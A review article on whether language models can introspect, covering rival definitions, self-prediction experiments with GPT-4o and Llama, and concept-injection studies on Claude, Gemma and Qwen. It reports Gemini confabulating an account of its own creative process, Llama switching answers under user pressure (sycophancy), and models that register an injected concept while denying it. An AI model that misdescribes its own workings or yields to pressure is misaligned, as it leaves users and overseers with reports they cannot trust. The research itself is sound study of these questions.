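# Introspection in language models: the self-prediction and concept-injection experiments

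## What would count as introspection in a language model

In research on large language models, introspection means that a model reports facts about itself by drawing on its own internal states. A large language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. Psychologists and philosophers have long used "introspection" for the way people know their own thoughts and feelings, and researchers now want to know whether anything like it happens in models. Some test whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model can. Others insert a known concept partway through a model's computation and test whether the model reports it.

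Asking a model about its inner states provides little evidence of introspection. Models learn from text in which people describe their moods, hunches and trains of thought, so a model can produce a fluent account of an inner life whether or not the account matches anything inside it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, for example, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed that it had read the poem aloud several times while revising, which it had no way of doing. Comșa and Shanahan allow that a charitable reader could match some of the other steps to something real (thinking about the key characteristics of elephants might correspond to activity in the part of the network that represents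 elephants), but they think the model was much more likely mimicking human writers.

Such a report is usually called a confabulation, meaning a plausible self-description that was not caused by the internal state it describes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites psychological research going back to the 1970s in which people often make up explanations of their own behavior. A confabulated report can also be true, so checking a model's statements for accuracy isn't enough to show introspection.

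### How a model produces an answer

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 entries (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to more than a hundred in large ones. Each layer uses information from the surrounding text and adds its result to each token's list instead of replacing it. The numbers computed at each layer are the model's activations, and these are mostly what researchers mean by a model's internal states.

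A model computes new activations for every text. Its weights are numbers learned in training, and they don't change while the model answers. Finetuning, which Anthropic's *Glossary* describes as further training of an already trained model, changes the weights and so changes the model's behavior.

After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text, and runs the process again. So when a model comments on a sentence it has just written, that sentence is already part of its input and anyone else could read it too, and much of the argument about introspection depends on this.

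The sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then the probability of drawing token i is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and their probabilities are 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they become roughly 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2. The text therefore gets less predictable and odder as the temperature rises. The division by T happens after the last layer, so the network never receives the temperature as an input, and the only trace of it is in which tokens are drawn.

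### Four definitions

Most of the disagreement over definitions concerns privileged access. A model has privileged access if it has a way to get information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger as an example. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or some measurement.

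*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection by comparing two models. A model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly when asked, and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. The statement "I am GPT-4o" is true when GPT-4o produces it, but it is unlikely to be introspective, because the fact probably appears in the finetuning data or the prompt and M2 could report it too. Whether "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" is introspective depends on what M1 was trained on. If the training data contained many examples of negative feedback on M1's multiplications, M2 could draw the same conclusion from them. If it contained none, the report could be introspective.

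This definition is useful because researchers can test it without examining the model's internals. But it only rules out training data as the source of the fact. It leaves open how M1 arrived at the fact, and some of the remaining routes, such as the one in the temperature case below, don't look much like introspection.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), a study from Anthropic, which develops Claude, sets four conditions on the route from an internal state to the model's description of it. The first two are that the description must be accurate, which rules out a model that claims knowledge it doesn't have, and that it must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, since the transformer is the standard design for these systems,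 but it may give that answer because training taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture.

Lindsey's third condition, internality, requires that the state influence the description without going through text the model has already written. Suppose an experimenter pushes a model's activations toward some topic until the model keeps returning to it. After a few sentences, the model may remark that it seems obsessed. The remark is accurate and depends on the state, but the model could have inferred it from its own output, as any reader could.

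The fourth condition, metacognitive representation, is the most demanding. Lindsey requires the model to represent the thought internally as a thought, before or during the report. If someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that drive it to produce the word "love", it may begin "I am thinking about" as a normal reply, and the stimulation then supplies "love". The answer is correct, but nothing in the model registered the thought before the word came out. Lindsey says that he did not demonstrate metacognitive representation directly. He tests for it indirectly by asking the model whether it notices any unexpected thought. Stimulation toward "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes" to that question, so a correct answer needs some further step.

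Researchers disagree about how much that further step proves. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold. The rule would be reliable, and its reports would depend causally on the state, but it wouldn't monitor the state in any interesting sense. They compare real introspection to reflection in programming, where a program can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory as well as use them. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) adopt Lindsey's four criteria but use a weaker standard. For them, a model that detects a change inside itself has introspective access as long as its report meets the grounding and internality conditions and the change doesn't directly produce the answer. Settling the question takes evidence about the model's internal organization,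 because the threshold rule and a real self-monitor could give identical answers.

Comșa and Shanahan use a much weaker definition, which counts a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. The elephant poem example fails because it lacks this causal link. They call the definition lightweight because it doesn't require privileged access or assume that the mind is directly present to itself. This fits one family of philosophical accounts, which holds that people work out their own minds in much the same way they work out other people's.

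Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and, when the person wakes up, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The person reads the thermometer and answers correctly. An internal state caused the answer, but nobody would call it introspection. Song and colleagues require a process that yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could run using the same amount of computation or less, without special knowledge of the situation. The process only has to be more reliable than those alternatives, so it can still make mistakes.

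The definition needs the clause about computing power because a third party with a copy of the model and enough computing power could in principle measure every activation, and then no model would ever have privileged access to anything. Aoki and colleagues avoid this problem by instead limiting what the observer sees. Their strict version requires that the model can reliably recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, and that an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts can't.

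### The temperature dispute

Comșa and Shanahan chose the sampling temperature as their positive example of introspection partly because people have nothing like it, so a model can't just copy human reports. When they asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. They had more success when they told it to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a setting of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains, remarked on its own unconventional imagery, and answered "HIGH".

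The setting shapes the style of the sentence, and the model reasons about that style to produce its report. This causal chain counts as introspection under the lightweight definition. Comșa and Shanahan offered it as a conceptual example and did not measure how often the model gets the answer right.

Song and colleagues measured this on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Gemini models, because the original Gemini models were no longer available. They ran temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The requested sentence could be factual, crazy or neither, and its subject could be elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). Every model nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a crazy sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, largely regardless of the actual setting. The reports followed the style of the text, which the experimenter could change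 through the request.

In a second study, they took sentences written at low temperatures (0.5 and below) and high temperatures (1.5 and above). They compared a model judging its own temperature right after writing with models judging from the prompt and the finished sentence, including models that hadn't written it. The writer had no advantage, and neither the self-reports nor the outside predictions were more accurate than the random baseline. Aoki and colleagues describe this as a case in which an outside model can infer the temperature, which overstates how well the outside models did.

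A model could in principle judge its own temperature better than an outside model could. While it writes, its activations encode its predictions of the next token, and a run of tokens that it had rated unlikely would be good evidence of a high temperature. An outside model lacks those predictions and would have to substitute its own. These four models showed no sign of using this advantage. That is evidence against privileged access to temperature in these models, with these prompts, but we can infer little from it about other internal states.

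A correct answer like the one in the elephant example meets the causal definition but fails the one that requires privileged access. It also fails Lindsey's internality condition, since the information travels through the written sentence. Binder's definition handles this case worst. The setting is nowhere in the training data, so a stronger model given only that data and the question would have no basis for answering, and the answer could therefore pass the definition as written. Lindsey criticizes the definition in general terms for not excluding what a model can infer by reading its own output, an exclusion that would be easy to add.

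### Facts about behavior and access to current states

Lindsey has another reservation about Binder's definition, which would apply even to the repaired version. Binder and colleagues mostly study facts of the form "if I were given this prompt, I would answer in this way". Lindsey would rather call knowledge of such facts self-modeling, and keep "introspection" for a model's access to its own current internal states. For a person, knowing that you would order the fish is self-modeling, while noticing that you are hungry is introspection.

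*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) draws the line elsewhere. It defines introspection as latent reasoning over a model's own policy (how it responds to inputs), which puts behavior at the center. The distinction can also be unclear in practice. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by self-simulation, computing the answer it would give without writing it out and then working out the property it was asked about. If they are right, the prediction draws on a current internal state, the unwritten answer. Singh and colleagues accept that such a process would involve privileged access, but it would not require the model to represent its own states as states.

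There are clearer cases of self-modeling without introspection in Lindsey's sense. He and his coauthors had earlier studied how a model distinguishes people and things it knows about from those it doesn't. They found that the mechanism for judging whether it knows about something appears to run separately from the mechanisms that retrieve the facts. Such a model can be right about what it knows without using the knowledge itself.

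## Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Binder and colleagues turned their definition into an experiment by teaching two models the same facts about one of them. If the model the facts describe then predicts its own behavior better than the other model does, it seems to be using something the facts don't contain. They ran the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B. These models all date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones.

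### How the experiment works

The experimenters give a model a prompt such as "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" at temperature 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token, and record the answer, for example "Togo". They then ask about a property of that answer, such as "If you were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, what would be the second character of your response?" The correct answer is "o". They also ask whether a number the model gave would be even or odd, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They ask about a property because a model asked for its whole answer could ignore the hypothetical framing and just respond to the prompt inside it.

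Binder and colleagues finetuned each model on about 30,000 questions about itself, drawn from six datasets that included Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries and colors, and school science questions. They tested it on six other datasets, which included stories, animals and exam questions. The properties they asked about stayed the same, so a model that had learned to give the second character of a country's name had to do the same for an animal's.

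The models also had to answer without chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer). A model that could first write "Lion" would only have to read off the "i". Without that step, it has to work out both the animal and the letter internally.

The outside predictor gets the same number and mix of examples. Finetuning Llama on its own answers slightly changes how it answers, so Binder and colleagues recorded the finetuned Llama's answers and trained GPT-4o on those. This should favor GPT-4o a little, because its examples come from the model it has to predict.

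### The results

The baseline is a predictor that always gives the most common answer for that type of question. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, then always guessing "even" scores 80%. The paper plots these baselines but doesn't give their values. Before finetuning, the models scored close to their baselines. Finetuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. Part of the gain came from fewer refusals, since the original models refused about half of the questions and each refusal counted as an error.

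Llama predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. A difference in general ability could explain one of these gaps but not both. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was statistically significant but only 0.8 points.

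Training GPT-4o on more examples didn't close the gap. When Binder and colleagues varied the amount of training data, its accuracy at predicting Llama rose from 30.8% with 1,000 examples to 35.2% with 10,000 and then stopped improving. (With 30,000 examples, this analysis gives 35.1%, while the main comparison gives 31.8%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but Llama's lead is at least 13 points either way.) Changing the wording of the questions also made little difference. GPT-4o saw questions about "you" paired with another model's answers, which might have confused it. Replacing "you" with "another model" raised its accuracy at predicting GPT-4 only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4's accuracy at predicting itself was 48.6%.

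### Calibration and changed behavior

Binder and colleagues also asked whether a model's predictions reflect how likely its various answers are. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is "a" for cat and bat and "e" for bear. A perfectly calibrated model asked for the second letter of its answer would say "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. The finetuning couldn't have taught this directly, because it used only temperature-0 answers, so for this prompt the model would have seen only "a".

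To measure calibration, the researchers sampled answers and predictions 20 times for each of 1,000 prompts, grouped the outcomes by how often they occurred, and averaged the gap between actual and predicted frequency. For Llama and the second letter of an animal's name, the gap was 23.0 points before finetuning, 21.3 after cross-prediction training and 8.7 after self-prediction training. GPT-4o showed a self-prediction advantage on all four reported properties. Llama did not, because on questions about ethical choices its gap was larger after self-prediction training (25.3) than after cross-prediction training (19.5).

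Another test changed the model's behavior and checked whether its predictions about itself changed to match. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and finetuned it again on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts, with no questions about hypothetical behavior. They then tested it only on held-out prompts where this finetuning had changed its answer.

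On these prompts, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%. Adjusting for the possibility that finetuning had made its answers more uniform barely changed these figures (36.3% and 21.3%). The gap was wider for GPT-4, at 33.6% against 12.2%. Llama averaged 30.4% against 19.5%, but on questions about which multiple-choice options it would pick, its predictions matched the old behavior 69.6% of the time. The paper describes the GPT-3.5 result as weaker, but the figures it prints for that result are identical to those it gives elsewhere for accuracy before and after self-prediction training, apparently by mistake.

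### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suspect that models predict their own behavior through self-simulation. Suppose a model is given the prompt "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of its continuation. Its earlier layers would compute the likely continuation, "Fuji", just as they would if the prompt stood alone, and later layers would then extract the "u". The calibration results suggest that the model might simulate a distribution of possible answers this way, not only the most likely one.

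This would explain why self-prediction is much less accurate after the first word. A model normally computes the second word of a response only after writing the first, and a model that must answer immediately cannot do this. GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its answer 61.6% of the time, the second 15.1% and the third 8.6%. Llama's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 12.2% and 6.1%. Accuracy on characters fell less (58.4%, 49.3% and 38.7% for GPT-4o), which is expected if the first few characters usually belong to the first word.

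Most models also failed to beat the baseline when asked to predict the name of a story's main character, the length of a response, or whether their movie review would be positive. All of these depend on long stretches of text. But later words are harder for any predictor, so the pattern doesn't prove self-simulation. Binder and colleagues inferred the mechanism from behavior and did not look for it in the activations.

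In one test, Llama predicted its own behavior well above chance but had no advantage over GPT-4o. In the October 2024 preprint of their study, Binder and colleagues tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user, by having models predict whether Llama would switch its answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama's accuracy was 74.5%, against a 50% baseline, and GPT-4o's was 76.5%. The published version omits these figures. Without the comparison to GPT-4o, Llama's result would have looked like self-knowledge. GPT-4o may have done as well because giving in to pressure depends on general features of the question, such as its difficulty, which another model can learn from examples.

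### The similarity objection

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald suggest that the self-prediction advantage may come from similarity. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and a model is most similar to itself. If GPT-4o predicts Llama's answer by working out what it would say itself, it will be wrong wherever the two models disagree. Llama can use the same method on itself without these errors. But another model that answered like Llama would do just as well, and the method requires no awareness of whose behavior is being predicted. Binder and colleagues deliberately picked pairs of models that behave differently, which would make the advantage from similarity larger.

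Binder and colleagues' own data fit the objection. They compared every model's predictions with every model's behavior. The GPT-4o trained to predict Llama matched Llama's behavior 32% of the time and its own behavior 42% of the time. The Llama trained to predict GPT-4o matched GPT-4o's behavior 37% of the time and its own 45% of the time. The other cross-trained models show the same pattern. So even after training on thousands of examples of another model's answers, these models were apparently still answering partly for themselves. Self-simulation would also lead to this result, and the two explanations are compatible, since a model might predict itself by computing its own answer and predict others badly because it does the same for them.

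A better control would be a second model that is almost a copy of the first. Song, Hu and Mahowald used this control to test whether a model's answers to questions about language predict the probabilities it assigns to text better than a nearly identical model's would. They found no evidence that they do. An exact copy would predict a model as well as the model predicts itself, even if the model could introspect. But where two near-copies behave differently, the answers of a model with access to its own states should match its own behavior.

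The changed-behavior test comes fairly close to this. GPT-4o before and after the second round of finetuning are closely related models, and the test covers only prompts on which they disagree. The predictions tended to match the current model, so they can't come from a fixed set of facts about the old one, which makes memorization an unlikely explanation. Similarity is still a possible explanation, since the changed model resembles itself more than its earlier version, and a change in how it completes a prompt would carry over to a question that contains the prompt. Binder and colleagues argue that another model would be unlikely to anticipate the shift, but they did not test this by giving another model the same finetuning data.

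How much this weakens the result depends on the definition of introspection. If privileged access only means doing better than an outsider with the same training data, the result stands, because being the same model is how the model gets its advantage. If introspection requires a model to consult its states as its own, the experiment doesn't show it. Lindsey would classify these predictions as self-modeling either way. By his criteria, the changed-behavior test is some evidence of grounding, since changing the model changed its predictions. It is not evidence of metacognitive representation, because a model can compute "Fuji" and extract the "u" without registering that "Fuji" is its own thought.

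### Later comparisons

Li and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, extended the comparison from models' behavior to their internals. They finetuned models to describe what their internal features encode and how parts of the computation affect the result, using existing interpretability methods to get the correct answers. They also trained models to predict whether their answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them. Similarity may help here too, since a model's later layers already use the activations its earlier layers produce, while another model has to learn what they mean.

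In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) examined a model's activations instead of its statements. They asked whether the activations contain private information about whether the model will answer a question correctly. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would answer correctly. One probe read the activations of the model being predicted while it processed the question. Others read the activations of a different model processing the same question.

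On the full test sets, a probe on the model's own activations had little or no advantage over a probe on another model's. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe on Gemma can predict Llama's correctness fairly well just by detecting whether Gemma will succeed. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, all three models' own probes had an advantage of about 5%, which grew from the early and middle layers onward. They think this advantage reflects each model's retrieval of its own stored facts. In mathematics there was still no advantage.

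The factual result is the better evidence that models contain information about themselves that outside models lack, because it holds on questions where similarity to the target can't help the outside model. The size of the gap is harder to interpret. On these questions, the outside model succeeds exactly when the target fails, so anything the outside model's activations encode about its own success will mislead the probe, which may inflate the gap. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model can report it.

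Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) returned to the model's own answers in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using more varied and realistic questions than Binder's. They built an automated system in which one model searches another's responses for odd behavior, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Each experiment yields a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit would change the model's behavior, and running the edited prompt gives the answer.

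For the self-versus-other comparison, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on 23,944 of these questions about themselves and, separately, on the same number about the other model. The test used 1,497 new questions about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well as the trained models or slightly better, though it had no training on either model and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit.

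This conflicts with Li's result, which came from the same pair of models but on the narrower question about hints. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why. The effect may be fragile, and they point out that Binder found no self-advantage with hints in GPT-4o and Llama 70B. A model may also need to learn its general habits from the examples before private information can improve its predictions, and this takes more data when the questions are varied. Finally, finetuning may change the model's behavior, so that the correct answers, which describe the model before finetuning, no longer match it. To test this, they used a version of Qwen trained with a penalty that kept its ordinary behavior nearly unchanged, and its predictions did not improve.

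Model size could also matter. Both models have about 8 billion parameters, and in Binder's experiments the weakest model, GPT-3.5, had almost no advantage in predicting itself. Self-simulation may also work poorly for predicting the effect of an edit, because the model would have to work out a long response to a prompt it hasn't been given in full. Binder's models failed to predict their own long responses even when they could see the prompt.

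## Can a model notice a concept planted in its activations?

The self-prediction experiments compare a model's answers with its behavior, so they can't show which internal state an answer draws on. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey instead plants a concept in a model's activations and asks the model whether it notices anything. Since he chose the concept, he knows the right answer.

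### How concept injection works

To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer, at the last token before the answer. He does the same for 100 baseline words, such as "gondolas" and "patience", and subtracts their average:

v = a(bread) − average of a(w) over the baseline words w

Whatever the prompts have in common cancels out, leaving a vector v that is roughly the part specific to bread. While the model processes a different prompt, he adds a multiple of v at the same layer. The activations h become h + s·v, where s is the strength of the injection.

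Suppose the activations had only two numbers, (5, 1) for bread and (3, 2) for the average. The bread vector would be the difference, (2, −1), and injecting it at strength 2 would add 4 to the first number and subtract 2 from the second. Real activations have thousands of numbers. Researchers also use this technique, called steering, to change what a model talks about. A strong bread vector makes its answers drift toward bread.

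In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues while the model answers. The prompt is the same in control trials, which have no injection, so the model can't infer the answer from the prompt.

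### What the Claude models reported

Lindsey tested nine Claude models. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, detecting the injection and naming the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials with no injection, none of the standard models claimed to detect one.

The 20% is a best case, measured at the most favorable strength and the most favorable layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Each combination of layer and strength had only 50 trials, so a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%. The gap between 20% and zero is still too large to be chance. Lindsey ran the experiments before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, and later models may do better or worse.

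A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect something before or as it named the concept. This rule excludes cases where the model could have inferred the injection from its own answer. In the successful trials, Opus 4.1 began by saying that it noticed an injected thought. Until then, its context contained the same text as in a control trial, so the difference in its response had to come from its activations.

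Detection is also harder to explain than naming, because steering alone could make the model say the word, as in Lindsey's "love" example. Models often described the thought as well, for instance saying it felt "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that these descriptions may be confabulated.

The result also depends on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

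### Simpler explanations

Injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions to which the answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections did not increase the number of "yes" answers.

A model steered toward bread might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it mention bread. To control for this, Lindsey changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept when it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

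Random vectors worked less well than concept vectors. Opus 4.1 noticed them only when they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual strength, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. The size of the disturbance alone therefore can't explain the main result. But subtracting concept vectors at strength 4 worked about as well as normal injection, which adds them. The words the model then claimed to notice, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made them up, although it may have detected a disturbance.

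Another possibility is that injection makes the model misread its input, since the vectors come from text. Lindsey injected a concept over the words of an unrelated sentence, such as one about a ticking clock. In one prompt, he asked what word the model thought of when it read the sentence, and in another he asked it to repeat the sentence. All the models he tested did both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. So the injected concept doesn't overwrite the text. This is weaker evidence of introspection, though, because a model steered toward bread could answer "bread" without noticing the injected concept. The Opus models also did much worse when Lindsey removed the instruction to answer immediately.

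### Detecting an injection without identifying it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model raised a false alarm in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only coherent answers. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer.

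Qwen made 4,733 wrong guesses, and 74.8% of them were "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant words unrelated to the injected concept, rather than the near misses we would expect if they had partial access to it, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is, and on this view correct guesses come from steering.

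They could also change identification much more than detection. In the standard prompt, the model replies "Ok" to the explanation of the experiment. When they replaced "Ok" with the injected word, such as "Bread", Qwen's identification rate rose by up to 17.7 points and its detection rate by at most 11.4. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, identification fell sharply, but detection did not.

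There is some evidence on the other side. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the opening exchange of a conversation. They stopped before asking about it, so the model could answer using only what it had stored from that exchange. When they gave it a list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer, it correctly picked "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". These figures come from the best of 24 prompts. Choosing correctly from a list also doesn't rule out Lederman and Mahowald's objection that an injection can make a concept more probable without the model recognizing that anyone injected it.

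Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that models can detect injections but still deny them. By default, injection raised the probability of a "yes" from only 0.2% to 0.3%. But in the later layers, "yes" became very likely, then unlikely again just before the output. When the researchers added a document to the prompt explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate, so a prompt that works for one model may not work for another.

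### A default "no" that injection switches off

A model could register an injection and still deny it if something in its later layers pushes the answer toward "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey coauthored, found such a mechanism in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The paper describes the model's activity in terms of features, which are recurring patterns extracted with a separately trained approximation of parts of the model.

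Without an injection, a group of features in the later layers, which Macar and colleagues call gates, pushes the model toward answering "no". An injection activates very many other features in the layers just after it, and these become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to the particular concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to things like interjections. Each has a small effect, but together they suppress the gates. Once the push toward "no" is weak enough, the model reports an injected thought.

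The researchers tested this by changing the gates directly. When they injected a concept but held the gates at their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they suppressed the gates as an injection would, without injecting a concept, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. They measured identification separately by starting the model's answer with "yes" and letting it name the concept. Holding the gates at their normal activity reduced identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's claim that detection and identification are largely separate.

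The gate mechanism is weak in the base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Base Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so its answers did not distinguish between the two. Lindsey had also found no net ability to detect injected concepts in the base Claude models he tested. Macar and colleagues then tested OLMo at each stage of its training. It first distinguished injection trials from control trials after direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Finetuning on good answers alone did not produce this ability.

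Training may also teach models not to report what they detect. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse requests.

### A general shift toward "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, argue that when small models seem to detect an injected concept in response to a yes-or-no question, the injection has caused a general shift toward "yes". They injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and measured how far the score for "yes" moved relative to the score for "no". At the strongest setting, the relative score for "yes" rose by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought and by 3.22 when they asked factual questions whose answer is no. Across 40 combinations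 of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

Lindsey used the same kind of control on Claude and found no problem, but he counted answers instead of measuring scores, which can hide a shift. Suppose the score for "yes" is 4 below the score for "no" on the injection question and 12 below it on the underwater question. Adding 3.2 to the "yes" score on both questions raises the probability of "yes" from about 2% to 31% on the injection question but leaves it below 0.02% on the underwater question, a change too small to notice in 50 or 100 answers.

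The evidence against this explanation is better in larger models. Lederman and Mahowald measured the probabilities at intermediate layers and found that injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no" on factual questions, but more likely on the injection question. Macar and colleagues tested whether a single "yes" direction could explain detection in Gemma. For pairs of easily detected concepts, they injected the difference between the two vectors and, separately, its negative. If detection depended on one direction, at most one of these injections could trigger it, but both did in 23.3% of pairs.

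Large models still have a narrower bias toward "yes" on questions that resemble the injection prompt. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether it detected a feeling of having hands, it said yes 29% of the time at one of the settings where detection worked best. When they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent answers. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At the layers they consider reliable, it said yes most often when asked about its own injected thoughts, but because of the bias, its raw detection rate probably still overstates how often it detects them.

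One way to avoid the bias toward "yes" is to ask the model where the injection is. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept over one of them, and asked which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But this only worked for injections in the first few layers, where changing the activations is close to changing the input.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) extended this test to six small and medium-sized models. (They also report the 0.999 correlation, but for the same model and settings as before, so it isn't independent confirmation.) The larger models all did better than chance, but the 1B version of Llama did not. Training the 1B model on examples of the task raised its average accuracy with ten sentences from 9.6% to 60.6%.

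Other small models gave no sign of detection when asked directly. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing. Ferrara also trained simple classifiers on the same activations in two of the models, and these identified the altered runs with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. The activations in those two models therefore contained information about the change that the models didn't report.

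### Tampering or just something unusual?

A model can pass Lindsey's test by detecting that something is odd, because the only odd trials are the ones with an injection. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they made the prompt odd without changing the model's activations. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

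Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but they also labeled many of the obsession trials as injections. On its own, this is only weak evidence against introspection, since the models could only choose between "injection" and "nothing". Singh and colleagues therefore gave them a third option, manipulation of the text. Llama performed near chance and tended to choose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "nothing". Gemma 3 27B also failed this version.

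They conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They leave open whether the models can introspect, and point out that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. A person can likewise feel dizzy without knowing whether the cause is illness or a stuffy room.

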